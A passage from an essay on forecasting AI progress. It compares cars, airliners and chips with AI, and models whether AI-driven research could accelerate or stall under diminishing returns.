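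Skilled forecasters have nevertheless tended to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, including the Riemann hypothesis. If an event happens, a 5 percent forecast for it has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

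In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that people should study the causes of growth directly rather than look for similar events in history. Analogies are more useful if they compare causes, such as what makes each gain difficult and whether engineers can avoid that difficulty.

### Six questions about cars, airliners, chips and AI

| Question | Cars | Airliners | Chips | AI |
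|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a physical law set the price of gains? | Yes | Yes | For clock speed | None known |
| Does the measure track what users want? | Only up to legal speeds | Partly | Mostly | Depends on the measure |
| Can people build and share the special conditions? | Roads, but not salt flats | Runways, but not empty airspace | Yes | Mostly |
| Do frontier gains become cheap? | Up to motorway speeds and somewhat beyond | Not supersonic speed | Yes, but more slowly now | Yes, very quickly |
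| Can the basic design change? | For records, but hardly for road use | Yes, but rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Does the technology speed its own research? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | Yes, most directly |

Cars and airliners need more energy to go faster because of air drag, which a better shape can reduce but not eliminate. Heat limits the clock speed of chips, but designers can improve performance in other ways. AI scaling laws are fitted to experiments, and a new design can change how steeply the computing power required rises with performance, as transformers seem to have done. AI still needs chips and electricity, so physics affects its cost indirectly.

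Drivers gain little from a top speed far above the legal limit. Airline passengers value shorter journeys, but each further increase in speed saves less time and costs more. Cheaper computing has been useful for almost everything people do with chips, though clock speed became a poor guide to performance after about 2004. In AI, success on real projects is much closer to what users want than training loss is.

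Governments can build roads for ordinary cars and runways for aircraft, but nobody can provide salt flats everywhere for the fastest cars or clear the people from under supersonic routes. A single chip factory or AI data centre can serve customers all over the world. People can also write automatic checks for AI's work, though not for every kind, which is why the table has "mostly".

Many ordinary cars can now exceed the 1924 land speed record, but none comes close to the 1964 record. Subsonic flights became cheaper, but supersonic travel did not, and no cheaper aircraft replaced Concorde. Computing kept getting cheaper for decades, although the cost per transistor now falls slowly, if at all. The cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score is still falling steeply.

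Jet engines transformed land speed records but are impractical on public roads. Airliners gained a great deal from switching to jets, but subsonic models have cruised at much the same speed since. Chip designers moved to multiple cores and then to special-purpose processors. AI developers moved from LSTMs to transformers and then added reinforcement learning for reasoning. A new design doesn't guarantee faster improvement, but it makes a plateau in the old one less informative about future progress.

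On most of these questions AI is closer to chips than to cars or airliners.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A faster car or airliner does almost nothing to help engineers design the next one. Better chips do speed up chip development, because designers use computers to lay out and test new chips. AI can contribute more to its own development, because it can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's researchers give them.

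Whether improvements in AI lead to runaway progress depends on how much further improvement each one makes possible. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if all its neutrons had appeared immediately, so the speed of growth depends on delays as well as on k.

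Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. Improvement could stall if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. It could contribute to steady growth, with AI gradually adding to the efforts of the whole economy. Or it could become explosive if an AI could quickly use its gains to get better software and more computing power.

A simple model connects this to diminishing returns. It assumes that each doubling of AI performance doubles the research done per month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling needs r times as much research as the one before, it takes r/2 times as long. Two of the table's rates come from Bloom and colleagues' estimates for other fields.

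| Research needed for each further doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times as much (as for chips) | 12 months | 6.9 months | 4 months |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 11 times as much (as for the US economy) | 12 months | 66 months | 363 months |

Every row shows diminishing returns, but progress speeds up in the first row and slows sharply in the last. Whether AI progress speeds up or slows depends on where AI falls between those rows and on whether better AI doubles the amount of research done.

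The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that AI would begin a powerful loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. AI companies can adopt their own tools quickly and face few regulatory barriers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that researchers were nowhere near such a loop, and that better technical design could not remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI.

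Some obstacles also lie within AI research. A new training method may work only at large scale, so researchers have to wait for expensive experiments. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to chips. If training runs that AI can't shorten take a fifth of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous would speed up the project only fivefold.
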